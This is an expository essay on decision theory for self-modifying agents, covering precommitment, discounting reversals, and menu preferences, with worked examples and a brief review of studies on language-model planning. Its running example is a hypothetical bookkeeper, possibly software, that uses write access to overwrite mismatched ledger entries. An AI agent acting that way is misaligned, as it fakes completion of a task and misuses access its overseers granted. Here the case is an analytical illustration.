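# Agents that can change their own options, permissions and goals

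## What it means for an agent to change its own options

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The standard theory takes the agent's beliefs, its ranking of outcomes and its options as given, and concerns which option it should choose. A self-modifying agent can also change those beliefs, rankings or options before it faces a later choice. A smoker does this in a small way by handing their cigarettes to a friend before a party, and a program could do it in a large way by rewriting its own source code.

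Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own later options, policy, goal or decision rule. These four are easy to confuse, so we illustrate them all with one agent, a bookkeeper (human or software) who is closing a company's annual accounts and has write access to the ledger.

The bookkeeper's *options* are the acts it will be able to take at some later point. It loses some by handing back its write access and gains some by acquiring a new reconciliation tool. *Permissions* are options that exist only because somebody has authorised them. A *capability* is what the agent can actually do. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, describes a similar split among philosophers of freedom. Some treat options as social opportunities, which are open as long as other people don't obstruct them. Others, including Schmidt, treat options as abilities. A bookkeeper who gives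 up write access but remembers the administrator's password has dropped a permission and kept a capability, so the ledger is now protected only if the bookkeeper chooses not to use the password. For agents built on language models, tools are the obvious example of options that can change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides such an agent into a frozen model and a surrounding layer of prompts, tools and coordinating code that can change.

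A *policy* is the rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next act, as defined in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). Under this definition, ordinary learning does not change a policy. Suppose the bookkeeper notices that one supplier bills twice and starts to check that supplier's invoices more often. Its behaviour has changed, but it was already following the rule "check more closely wherever errors have turned up", and only the history that feeds into the rule has grown. The policy changes when the bookkeeper replaces the rule. Everitt and colleagues also count accidental changes, such as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

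The *utility function* is the numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent uses to evaluate its acts. A bookkeeper that comes to rank closing the books early above closing them correctly has a new utility function, and will sooner or later behave differently. The *decision rule* turns the agent's ranking and beliefs into a choice. Two bookkeepers with the same ranking and the same beliefs can still choose differently if one judges each act by its average result and the other by the worst result it cannot rule out.

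Actual edits don't fit neatly into these categories. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) says that the things self-improving systems alter include prompts, code, tools, memories and update rules. One new line in a prompt could change a policy, a goal or both. These edits are all lasting changes under the definition in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Utilities, trees, menus and plans

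The numbers in a utility function need a meaning before anyone can calculate with them. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), explain it with three holidays. Somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the choice becomes a matter of indifference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok is worth

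$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0+\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1=\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

This weighted average, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, is the lottery's *expected utility*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks lotteries as if by their expected utility. Two of the axioms require the agent to rank every pair of options and to avoid circular rankings. The other two, continuity and independence, govern how it weighs chances.

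The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, but the person's preferences stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson point out that, for this reason, two people's utility functions can't show which of them would enjoy Cardiff more. Nor can utilities be compared between one agent's scales before and after its preferences change. A 12 on the later scale can't be compared with a 10 on the present one, because each number has meaning only in relation to others on the same scale.

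A single choice fits into a table, with a row for each act and a column for each way the world might be. A series of choices needs a *decision tree*. Each node is a point where the agent chooses or learns something, and each branch is an option or a piece of news. The set of options available at a later choice is a *menu*, and a self-modifying agent can often select its menus in advance, as a diner does by picking the restaurant. A *plan* specifies what to do at each later choice in the tree, which may depend on what the agent has learned by then.

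Decision trees pose few problems when the same agent, with the same preferences, decides at every node. But some options change the agent's beliefs and desires. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* argues that the instruction to maximise expected utility is then incomplete, because expected utility is always relative to a utility function and such a tree contains more than one.

### Why an extra option cannot hurt, and when it can

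There is a short argument that no agent should ever want a smaller menu. Let $A$ be a menu and $B$ a larger one that contains everything in $A$. An agent that always picks the best item gets the maximum of its utility over whichever menu it has, and

$$\max_{x\in B}u(x)\;\geq\;\max_{x\in A}u(x).$$

If menu $B$ contains every item in menu $A$, an agent choosing from $B$ can still take the best item in $A$, or something better if $B$ has it. For example, adding an item worth 4 to a menu whose best item is worth 10 leaves the menu's value at 10, while adding one worth 13 raises it to 13. The same argument works under uncertainty, using expected utilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expresses this intuition in *Harmful Options*, writing that a rational agent "shouldn't do worse by having more options".

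Paying to delete an option is not always a mistake. The inequality assumes an ideal agent, which overlooks nothing. The economist Dean Spears models a chooser that considers only some of the available options, and whose attention can shrink as the menu grows. Such a chooser can overlook the best item in a long list that it would have found in a short one, and may prefer either of two menus to both combined. Even for an ideal agent, the inequality bears on what the agent should want only under three further conditions.

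The agent must make its later choices by its present preferences. Suppose it will choose by a different utility function when the time comes. Then the menu $M$ is worth to it now not the maximum of its present utility but

$$u_{\text{now}}(x^{*}),\quad\text{where } x^{*} \text{ is the item in } M \text{ that maximises } u_{\text{later}}.$$

If an agent adds to its options, the best one available later will be at least as good by its later preferences. But that option may be worse by its present preferences than the one it would otherwise have chosen. The change in preferences need not be dramatic. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how people who prefer a large late reward to a small early one often switch when the small one comes within reach.

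An extra option can also leave an agent worse off just by being available. A longer list takes time and effort to go through, and anyone who could have chosen otherwise has to answer for the result. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin attacked the opposite view in a 1982 article, *Is More Choice Better than Less?*. According to course notes from Pomona College, that view holds that nobody has to take the additional option, so anyone who does not want it is no worse off. Resisting an option may also be a burden. Lecture slides from Columbia University present a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a diner values a salad at 4 and fish at 2, while the fish has a temptation value of 1 and the salad none. With both on the menu, the diner still orders the salad, but having to resist the fish reduces the value of the evening from 4 to 3.

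Schmidt cites a review of 50 experiments on "choice overload" in which the average effect of a larger selection was close to zero, with some experiments finding harm and others benefit. This is a good reason not to treat the drawbacks Dworkin describes as a general law, but they may still occur in a given case.

The remaining condition is that nobody else reacts to the agent's having the option. Andreou retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children unless he opens the safe. The owner expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he complies, to get rid of witnesses. So the owner takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and reels about the room, inviting the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before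 the police arrive. The owner's ability to respond sensibly to a threat had put the family in danger, and he was safer without it. Milder cases are common. The Pomona notes mention a college whose relaxed alcohol rules expose students to pressure to drink that a ban would have spared them. Yudkowsky tests his maxim on Newcomb's problem, where the other party reacts in advance to a prediction of the agent's choice.

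### One permission and three ways of choosing

In this version of the bookkeeper example, the first condition fails and the others hold. Today the bookkeeper may keep its write access or drop it. Next week it will either finish the job by tracing every mismatch to its source, or take a shortcut and overwrite the entries that do not match. It needs only read access to finish, but the shortcut requires write access. By its present preferences, finishing is worth 10 and the shortcut 4. By the preferences it will have next week, when it is tired and close to the deadline, the shortcut is worth 12 and finishing less, say 8. Keeping write access carries no penalty, nobody else responds to the bookkeeper having it, and dropping it makes the shortcut impossible.

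A *naive* chooser starts the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will carry the plan out. The naive bookkeeper sees three plans: drop the permission and finish, keep it and finish, or keep it and take the shortcut. The first two are both worth 10, so it sees no reason to take even slight trouble to drop the permission. It keeps the permission and intends to finish. Next week, the shortcut is worth 12 to it and finishing is worth 8, so it overwrites the entries and ends with an outcome worth 4 by its original preferences.

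A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best act now in the light of them. It therefore works through the tree from the far end. With write access in hand next week it would take the shortcut, so it crosses out "keep it and finish" as a plan that it will not in fact follow. That leaves 4 for keeping the permission and 10 for dropping it. The difference is the most it would pay: at any price below 6 it drops the permission, and at a price of 7 it keeps the permission and walks into the shortcut with its eyes open. Doubt about the future lowers the price. If the bookkeeper gives its change of preferences a probability $p$, keeping the permission has an expected utility of

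$$(1-p)\cdot 10+p\cdot 4=10-6p,$$

and dropping it is worth at most $6p$, which comes to 3 if the odds are even.

A *resolute* chooser carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even though nothing external binds it to do so. The resolute bookkeeper keeps its write access but finishes the job without using it.

| Way of choosing | The permission today | The act next week | Result by present preferences |
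|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps it | shortcut | 4 |
| Sophisticated | drops it at a price *c* below 6 | finishes | 10 − *c* |
| Resolute | keeps it | finishes | 10 |

On these figures resoluteness looks clearly best, since it achieves what the sophisticated bookkeeper achieves without paying the price. But it is unclear whether any agent can be resolute. At each node, a sophisticated chooser considers only what lies ahead, while a resolute one must also consider an earlier plan that no longer affects any payoff. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) models the contrast as a game between the agent's successive selves. Sophisticated choice results when each self plays for itself, while resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed, requires them to cooperate. The paper calls the psychological feasibility of that cooperation a fundamental problem.

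Steele and Stefánsson are more sceptical. They hold that resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that rule out changing attitudes, and the bookkeeper's attitudes change. If next week's bookkeeper cares about honouring its plan, they would say, that concern should be counted in next week's payoffs. If it adds 5 to the value of finishing, then finishing is worth 13 and the alternative 12. The bookkeeper then finishes because it wants to, and a sophisticated chooser who foresaw this would also keep the permission. McClennen and others reply that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do even when it changes no payoff. Without some such defence, the 10 in the table's last row is merely assumed.

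The example also assumes that today's preferences are the ones that should count. Schmidt draws nearly the opposite lesson from the fact that preferences change. He thinks that because people's values change more than they expect, they have reason to keep their options open for the people they become. By next week the bookkeeper would agree, and would resent having lost the shortcut. Calling the change fatigue makes it easy to side with today's preferences. If the bookkeeper had instead learned that the accounts mattered less than it thought, the case for dropping the permission would be much weaker.

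Removing the same permission can therefore be worth 6, be worth nothing, or make things worse, depending on how the agent will choose and whose preferences count. How should an agent value a step that removes its own later choices? If removing them has drawbacks, can anyone, including the agent, hold it to an approved plan while it can still depart from that plan? A bookkeeper that can give up a permission might also be able to change how it ranks outcomes, or the rule by which it chooses. What does decision theory imply about an agent that uses its present rule to decide whether to keep that rule?

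## Ulysses and the agent whose preferences will change

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and survive, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Like the bookkeeper that drops its write access, he removes an option he would otherwise have later.

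Before the ship comes within earshot of the Sirens, Ulysses can have the crew tie him up, block his ears with wax like theirs, or listen untied and hope to hold his course. Suppose he values hearing the song and surviving at 10, surviving without hearing it at 7, and drowning at 0, and that anyone who hears the song untied steers for the rocks. A naive Ulysses plans to listen untied and sail on, which would be worth 10, but he steers for the rocks and drowns. A sophisticated Ulysses knows he would not carry out that plan, so he compares the ropes, worth 10, with the wax, worth 7. He would give up as much as 3 units of value for the ropes, but not 10, because without them he would use the wax and survive.

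In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) moves the story to a bar called the Sirens, which Ulysses passes on his way home to dinner with Penelope. His friends' shouts might make him go in against his own better judgement. That would be a lapse in rationality, and few people would object to his guarding against it. The case is harder if he will really prefer the bar once he is outside it, because going in will then be rational by the preferences he has at that time.

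### How a plan can reverse itself

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) showed that preferences can change in this way without an outside influence like the Sirens. Even with the same information and tastes, an agent's preferences can change over time if it discounts later outcomes at a rate that depends on how far away they are.

Strotz distinguishes two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in June as it is in September. If they care less about the champagne merely because it is months away, its weight will grow as the day approaches. He writes the value, at the present date $\tau$, of a plan that runs until $T$ as

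$$\Phi_{\tau}=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is what the person consumes at time $t$, $u$ is the satisfaction it brings, and $\lambda$ is the weight for a delay of $t-\tau$. As the present date moves forward, every delay shrinks, and the plan with the highest value today may no longer have the highest value tomorrow.

Suppose an agent can have either 6 at time 2 or 10 at time 3, and it multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + delay), which economists call hyperbolic discounting. At time 0, the early reward is worth 6/3 = 2 and the late one 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent plans to wait. At time 2, the early reward is worth its full 6 and the late one 10/2 = 5, so the agent takes the 6. Its preference switches half a period before the early reward is due.

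Under exponential discounting, the agent multiplies by the same factor $k$ for every period of delay. The late reward's value divided by the early one's is then

$$\frac{10k^{3-\tau}}{6k^{2-\tau}}=\frac{10k}{6},$$

which does not depend on the date $\tau$. If $k$ is above 0.6 the agent prefers to wait at every date, and if $k$ is below 0.6 it prefers the 6 at every date. An agent with $k=0.5$ is very impatient, but it never breaks a plan and has no use for ropes. The hyperbolic agent has no single $k$. Seen from time 0, the extra period of waiting multiplies the reward's weight by 3/4, which is above 0.6. Seen from time 2, it multiplies the weight by 1/2, which is below. Strotz proved that the exponential form is the only one under which an agent that keeps re-evaluating its plan will always confirm it.

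| Date of evaluation | Hyperbolic: 6 at time 2 | Hyperbolic: 10 at time 3 | Exponential, *k* = 0.8: 6 at time 2 | Exponential, *k* = 0.8: 10 at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.84 | 5.12 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.33 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experimental evidence of such reversals in people and other animals. Gul and Pesendorfer instead explain choices of this kind with preferences that include temptation but never reverse.

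### What binding is worth

At time 0, the hyperbolic agent's expected value is 2 if the early reward stays available, because the agent will take it, and 2.5 if the early reward is removed. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 in time-0 value to remove it. If the agent could give up part of the late reward instead, it would give up as much as 2 of the 10, since the remaining 8 at time 3 is also worth 2 at time 0.

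By time 2 the agent values the early reward at 6 and the later one at 5, so it would give up as much as 1 to get the early option back. This is why Ulysses tells his crew in advance to ignore him, and why a rope is no use if the agent can untie it for less than 1. A penalty of more than 1 for taking the early reward would work as well as removing the option, because the early reward would then be worth less than the later one.

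Strotz calls both methods precommitment and found many examples of it. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Where precommitment isn't possible, he recommends sophisticated choice, which he calls consistent planning. Consistent planning cannot get the hyperbolic agent the reward of 10, but it can stop the agent from spending anything at time 0 to prepare for a reward it will never collect.

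The social theorist Jon Elster has a narrower notion of binding. As Verbeek reports it, an agent commits itself when it acts now so that it will later have only some of the options it would otherwise have had. Binding itself must also be easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without it. Walking home by a street with no bar on it would qualify. A fine would not, since it makes an option worse without removing it. Giving up write access would not qualify either if the bookkeeper still remembers the administrator's password, since it could use the password to regain access.

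Elster takes preferring something to mean choosing it when it is on offer. He concludes that if Ulysses will prefer the bar, he will go in despite any earlier decision, so only binding can get him home. Verbeek rejects this view of preference and thinks a plan can make going home rational even if Ulysses is not bound.

### Why should the earlier preference win?

The 0.5 is what binding is worth to the agent at time 0. The agent at time 2 would count the same act as a loss of 1, and nothing so far shows that the first figure matters more. The earlier agent gets its way because it acts first, but that doesn't obviously give it the right to bind the later one.

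Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and that weighing their interests is as hard as comparing the utilities of different people. He compared them to a family of brothers, one of whom dies each year. The eldest controls the income from an estate. Because he knows the next brother will have different favourites, he can set up an irrevocable trust or spend heavily on his own favourites while he can. It's hard to see why the trust should reflect the wishes of the family rather than those of one brother.

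One defence of the earlier preference is that the agent at time 0 can judge better, because neither reward is close enough to tempt it. Strotz was drawn to this view. He would trust a Mr. Smith in the 1950s to divide his money between the Mr. Smiths of 1960 and 1970, and would let him bind himself as long as the arrangement started a couple of years later. Binding that begins at once worried Strotz more, because a person may use it to get an immediate pleasure that harms his later selves, as when he signs away years of income for cash today. But Strotz offered this rule partly for practical reasons, and thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable.

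Economists often side with the long view in the same way. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes research on credit markets which finds that people borrow too much and repay too late by the standards of a long-run self with no bias towards the present. The paper instead models borrowers whose preferences are consistent over time but whose patience varies at random. In this model, the long-run self no longer seems the right judge of their welfare.

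Verbeek points out that if Ulysses expects to regret a night in the bar, this gives him no special reason to decide beforehand, because he can also take it into account at the door. Verbeek thinks the earlier preference should win when the agent has grounds to distrust its later judgement. Ulysses knows that people make mistakes at the last minute. He might be wrong to distrust himself, and the evening might be better spent in the bar, but the risk of a last-minute mistake is a reason to settle the matter in advance.

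Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change in the same way. He would be foolish to bind himself to a life without girls, because he has no reason to think that his judgement at sixteen will be distorted, and what is good for him will have changed by then. On this view, a preference has no authority just because it came first, and an agent that wants to bind itself needs evidence about whether its present or future judgement is more reliable.

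The hyperbolic agent fits neither case neatly. It knew both amounts and both dates at time 0, so its later preference is no better informed. But it makes no mistake about the facts at time 2 either. Calling that preference distorted assumes that nearness alone should not count for so much. This assumption is plausible, but it is a judgement about what the agent ought to care about, and it does not follow from the arithmetic of discounting.

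### When the forecast is wrong

An agent that binds itself also gives up the chance to respond to news. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the late reward will fall through, and that the agent will find this out at time 2. If it has removed the early option it can expect $2.5(1-q)$. If it has not, it takes the 6 whatever happens, which is worth 2. Binding is then worth

$$2.5(1-q)-2=0.5-2.5q,$$

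so a 10% risk halves its value and a 20% risk wipes it out.

The agent may also be wrong about its own future choices. Keep the risk at 10%, but suppose that the agent would have waited for the late reward unless it heard bad news. It could then expect $0.9\cdot 2.5+0.1\cdot 2=2.45$ if left free, but only 2.25 if bound. If at time 0 it thinks it equally likely to wait or to give in, its expected value if left free is 2.225, so binding gains it only 0.025. If binding has any other drawback worth more than that, the agent should leave its options open. Strotz argues that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain in this way about both their future tastes and their future opportunities.

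Some forms of binding do less harm when the forecast is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retirement scheme that starts a month after the employee signs up and requires a month's notice to leave. For the hyperbolic agent, it would be enough to require that it claim the 6 one period in advance. At time 1 it still prefers to wait, by 3.33 to 3, so it would not claim the 6, but it could still do so if bad news had arrived by then.

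The agent might even be wrong about why it discounts. Suppose that a breakdown would wipe out any reward still to come, and that the agent does not know how often breakdowns happen. If it spreads its belief over the possible breakdown rates $h$ with density $e^{-h}$, the chance that a reward survives a delay $d$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-h}e^{-hd}\,dh=\frac{1}{1+d}.$$

At time 0 this agent values the rewards at 2 and 2.5, as the hyperbolic agent does. But if it reaches time 2 without a breakdown, it has learned that breakdowns are rarer than it expected. The chance of surviving one more period is now 3/4, so the late reward is worth 7.5 and the agent waits. Binding itself would gain it nothing, but no one could have known this from its valuations at time 0.

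*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests telling the two motives apart by offering people both commitment arrangements and flexible ones. Those who know they struggle with temptation should pay for commitment, while those who discount because the future is uncertain should pay for flexibility. People who do not understand their own motives are unlikely to pay for either.

### Do language-model agents foresee their own choices?

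A sophisticated agent has to predict what it will do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied the related question of how far discounting and short planning help to explain what language models do in games. They tested the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

Each model played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. In one game the players contributed to a public good, in another they contributed to prevent a possible loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10. The models played 500 scenarios per game, both without instructions about what to value and under 24 personas, such as one that cared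 only about the environment.

Abels and colleagues then fitted a utility function together with five parameters for imperfect choice. One is a discount factor $\delta$ for later rounds. Another, $\omega$, is the probability that the model looks only at the current round instead of planning to the end of the game. The remaining three cover imprecise choice, a tendency to repeat the last act or avoid it, and random lapses. Leaving the lapses aside, the probability of an act is

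$$(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}+\omega\,p_{\text{one}},$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are its probabilities under full and one-round planning.

The fitted model predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed perfect planning and almost no randomness. But that comparison removes all the imperfections at once, so it does not show that discounting or short planning made the difference. Abels and colleagues publish estimates of preferences, but not of $\delta$ or $\omega$. When models were told to care only about the environment, their estimated weight on it averaged 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.423 in the one about a shared resource. Without a persona, the models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in one-off questions but gave it almost no weight in the games. Forecasts of play based on the one-off answers would have underestimated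 how much the models kept for themselves, even in the last round, where there is nothing left to plan.

The study implies little about whether language models predict their own later choices, because the agent fitted to their behaviour is naive by construction. Its discount factor is the same for every round, so discounting is exponential and the reversal that Strotz described cannot occur. When the agent plans over the full horizon, it also assumes that it will choose optimally in every later round, even though it sometimes looks only one round ahead. If $\omega=0.2$, the average that the researchers assumed before seeing any data, the probability that the agent plans fully in all of rounds two, three and four of a five-round game is only $0.8^3\approx 0.51$, and its plan in round one makes no allowance for this.

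Other evidence suggests that models have limited foresight. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal states contain information about the reasoning it is about to write. For a model trained on the task, the five best guesses from these states included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern, and off-the-shelf models did much worse. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models playing four-in-a-row wrote out deeper lines of play but chose moves as if they had ignored them. A model could therefore describe its later choices correctly and still not act on that description.

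It is also unclear whether language models have a discount function to foresee. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, and most did not respond to the amounts and delays in the orderly way discounting requires. *Artificial Finance* (2025), which tested older models, estimated that four of seven valued a reward more the longer they had to wait for it.

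A better test would let the agent pay to restrict its own later choice. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), economists have taken demand for commitment devices as evidence that people foresee their own reversals. A language model could face the choice between 6 and 10, with an offer at time 0 to remove the 6 for a small fee. If it took the 6 whenever the 6 was available, but paid beforehand to remove it, that would be good evidence of foresight. A refusal to pay would be harder to interpret, since the model might be naive or might rightly expect to wait for the 10.

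## Menus and the value of an option before it is used

Suppose someone books a restaurant today and will choose the dish tomorrow. If they already know they will want fish, a restaurant that serves fish and lamb is no better for them than one that serves only the same fish. If they are unsure, they may prefer the longer menu to one with only fish or only lamb. Unlike Ulysses, who wanted fewer options because he expected to choose badly, this diner expects to choose well but does not yet know which dish that will be.

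The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out what such a diner's choices between restaurants reveal. He put three conditions on the diner's ranking of menus. First, the diner can compare any two menus, and the comparisons never form a cycle. Second, a menu is at least as good as any shorter menu it contains, which economists call *monotonicity*. Third, if adding a dish to a menu makes no difference, adding it to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either. For example, if adding soup to a menu of fish and lamb makes no difference, the diner presumably never prefers soup to both of them, and adding pasta to the menu doesn't change that.

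Kreps proved that, for a finite list of dishes, a ranking of menus meets these conditions exactly when there is a set of possible tastes $S$ for which the value of a menu $x$ is

$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\max_{b\in x}U(b,s).$$

Here $U(b,s)$ is the value of dish $b$ to the diner under taste $s$, weighted by how likely that taste is. Tomorrow the diner will discover their taste and order the best dish for it, so the value of the menu is the sum, over all possible tastes, of the value of the best dish for each. A diner with only one possible taste values a menu as much as its best dish, so they can't strictly prefer a menu of fish and lamb to both fish alone and lamb alone. A diner who has both preferences behaves as if they had at least two possible tastes. Kreps derived this list of tastes from the diner's choices rather than assuming it.

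### Keeping a tool for a situation that may not arise

The formula also fits an agent that is unsure about its circumstances rather than its tastes. Suppose an agent has two tools and will face one of two equally likely situations. Tool A yields 10 in the first situation and 0 in the second, while tool B yields 0 in the first and 8 in the second. A alone is worth 5 and B alone is worth 4. With both, the agent uses whichever tool fits, which is worth

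$$\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 8=9.$$

Deleting B takes the agent from 9 to 5, so it is worthwhile only if keeping B has a downside greater than 4. That downside might be maintenance, or the risk that somebody else misuses the tool.

B is worth 4 on its own, and it adds the full 4 to a menu containing A only because A yields nothing in the second situation. If A yielded 3 there, A alone would be worth 6.5 and the pair would still be worth 9, so B would add only 2.5. The value an agent loses by deleting a tool therefore depends on which other tools it has kept.

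The calculation also assumes that the agent knows which situation it is in before it picks a tool. Without that knowledge, it picks A and gets 5 on average, and B adds nothing. Suppose instead that it gets a signal that is right with probability $r$. Following the signal is worth $9r$, so B adds $9r-5$ if that is positive. If the signal is right 80% of the time, B adds 2.2. If it is right less than 5/9 of the time, B adds nothing, because the agent does better by ignoring the signal and always using A.

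An observer who saw only which tools the agent kept could not work out its beliefs. The agent might keep a tool because it thinks a situation is likely, or because it thinks the stakes there are high. For example, if the first situation had a probability of 1/4 and A yielded 20 in it, while B yielded 16/3 in the second, the three menus would again be worth 5, 4 and 9. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, identifies this problem in the existing models and tries to solve it by letting the choice of menu vary with information that the observer can also see.

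### What lotteries on the menu reveal

Kreps's result also does not identify a unique set of tastes. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) imagine an agent that ranks menus of up to three dishes only by length, preferring longer ones. One explanation gives the agent three possible tastes, each with a different favourite worth 2 and the other two dishes worth 1. Another gives it three tastes that score the dishes 2, 1 and 0, with each dish getting a different score under each taste. A menu's value is the sum of the best score it offers under each taste, so menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first explanation and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both explanations produce the same ranking of menus, although only the first includes ties between dishes.

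Their remedy was to let menus contain lotteries, such as a coin toss between dishes 2 and 3. For example, a toss between dishes 1 and 2 could be added to a menu that has dish 1 and the first toss. Under the first explanation, the addition is worthless and the menu's value stays at 5. Under the second, there is a taste for which dish 1 is worth 1, dish 2 is worth 2 and dish 3 is worth 0. For that taste, the old items are worth 1 each and the new toss is worth 1.5, so the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. An observer could tell the explanations apart by asking whether the agent would give up anything for the extra lottery.

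Dekel and colleagues showed that this works in general. They require each later taste to rank lotteries by expected utility, and they require the agent to be indifferent to permission to toss a coin between items already on the menu. With a few technical conditions, the set of tastes is then essentially unique. (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues strengthened two of the paper's other axioms in a 2007 corrigendum, having found counterexamples to the originals.)

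They also dropped monotonicity, so an agent in their model may prefer a shorter menu. In the additive version of the model, tastes that the agent would rather not be able to satisfy later enter the sum with a minus sign. In a version of Kreps's setting without monotonicity, the same taste can have a plus sign in one explanation of the agent's choices and a minus sign in another. When the menus contain lotteries, each taste has only one possible sign, so an observer can tell from menu choices which future tastes the agent wants to provide for and which it wants to guard against.

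### A shortcut that does harm without being taken

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, concentrate on an agent that wants to guard against temptation. Its value for a menu $A$ is

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y).$$

The function $u$ is the agent's considered ranking, which it would follow if it could settle the choice now. The function $v$ measures how tempting each item is. Faced with the menu, the agent picks the item with the highest $u+v$, a compromise between the two. It ends up with the $u$ of that item minus the cost of self-control, which is the difference in $v$ between the most tempting item and the one it picked.

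Let work have $u=10$ and $v=0$, and let a shortcut have $u=4$ and $v=5$. Work alone is worth 10. With both on the menu, work scores 10 on $u+v$ and the shortcut scores 9, so the agent still works, but the menu is worth only

$$\max(10+0,\;4+5)-5=5.$$

The agent would give up as much as 5 to delete an option it won't take. An observer who looked only at what it did would see no reason for this.

If the shortcut's temptation rises to 8, the shortcut scores 12 against 10, so the agent gives in and the menu is worth $12-8=4$. The agent no longer loses any value to self-control, because it isn't resisting anything. Between these two cases, the menu is worth $10-v$ until the temptation $v$ reaches 6, and 4 from there on, because a stronger temptation lowers the menu's value only while the agent resists it.

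At $v=8$ the agent would give up as much as 6 to delete the shortcut, the same amount the sophisticated bookkeeper would give up to drop its write access. The bookkeeper's preferences were going to change, but this agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent ranks acts together with the menus they come from, and it always prefers "work, with no shortcut available" to "work, with the shortcut available". Gul and Pesendorfer show that when the temptation is impossible to resist, their model and Strotz's imply the same behaviour.

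The two accounts differ over who gains from deleting an option. In Strotz's account, the later self loses something when the earlier self deletes an option, so the deletion is never a clear improvement. For the tempted agent, the deletion is a clear improvement because there is only one set of preferences to satisfy. That result comes from the choice of model, so it doesn't explain why the earlier preference should win. If the same menu choices fit both accounts, they can't be evidence that the agent has one enduring point of view rather than two successive ones.

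### Telling the two motives apart

Kreps's model applies when the agent trusts itself to choose well later but does not yet know what it will need. Gul and Pesendorfer's model applies when the agent knows what it wants but expects to be tempted by something else on the menu. An observer can tell these cases apart by offering the agent each item alone and then both together.

| Agent | First item alone | Second item alone | Both | Most it would pay to delete the second |
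|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools A and B | 5 | 4 | 9 | nothing (it would pay up to 4 to keep B) |
| Work and a shortcut, no temptation | 10 | 4 | 10 | nothing |
| Work and a shortcut, *v* = 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Work and a shortcut, *v* = 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the agent values having both items on the menu more than having either one alone, it wants flexibility. If it values the pair less than the better item alone, it has some motive for commitment. Gul and Pesendorfer base their model on the assumption that the combined menu always ranks between the two separate ones, with ties allowed, and call this *set betweenness*. The two tools violate it, since the pair's value of 9 does not lie between 4 and 5.

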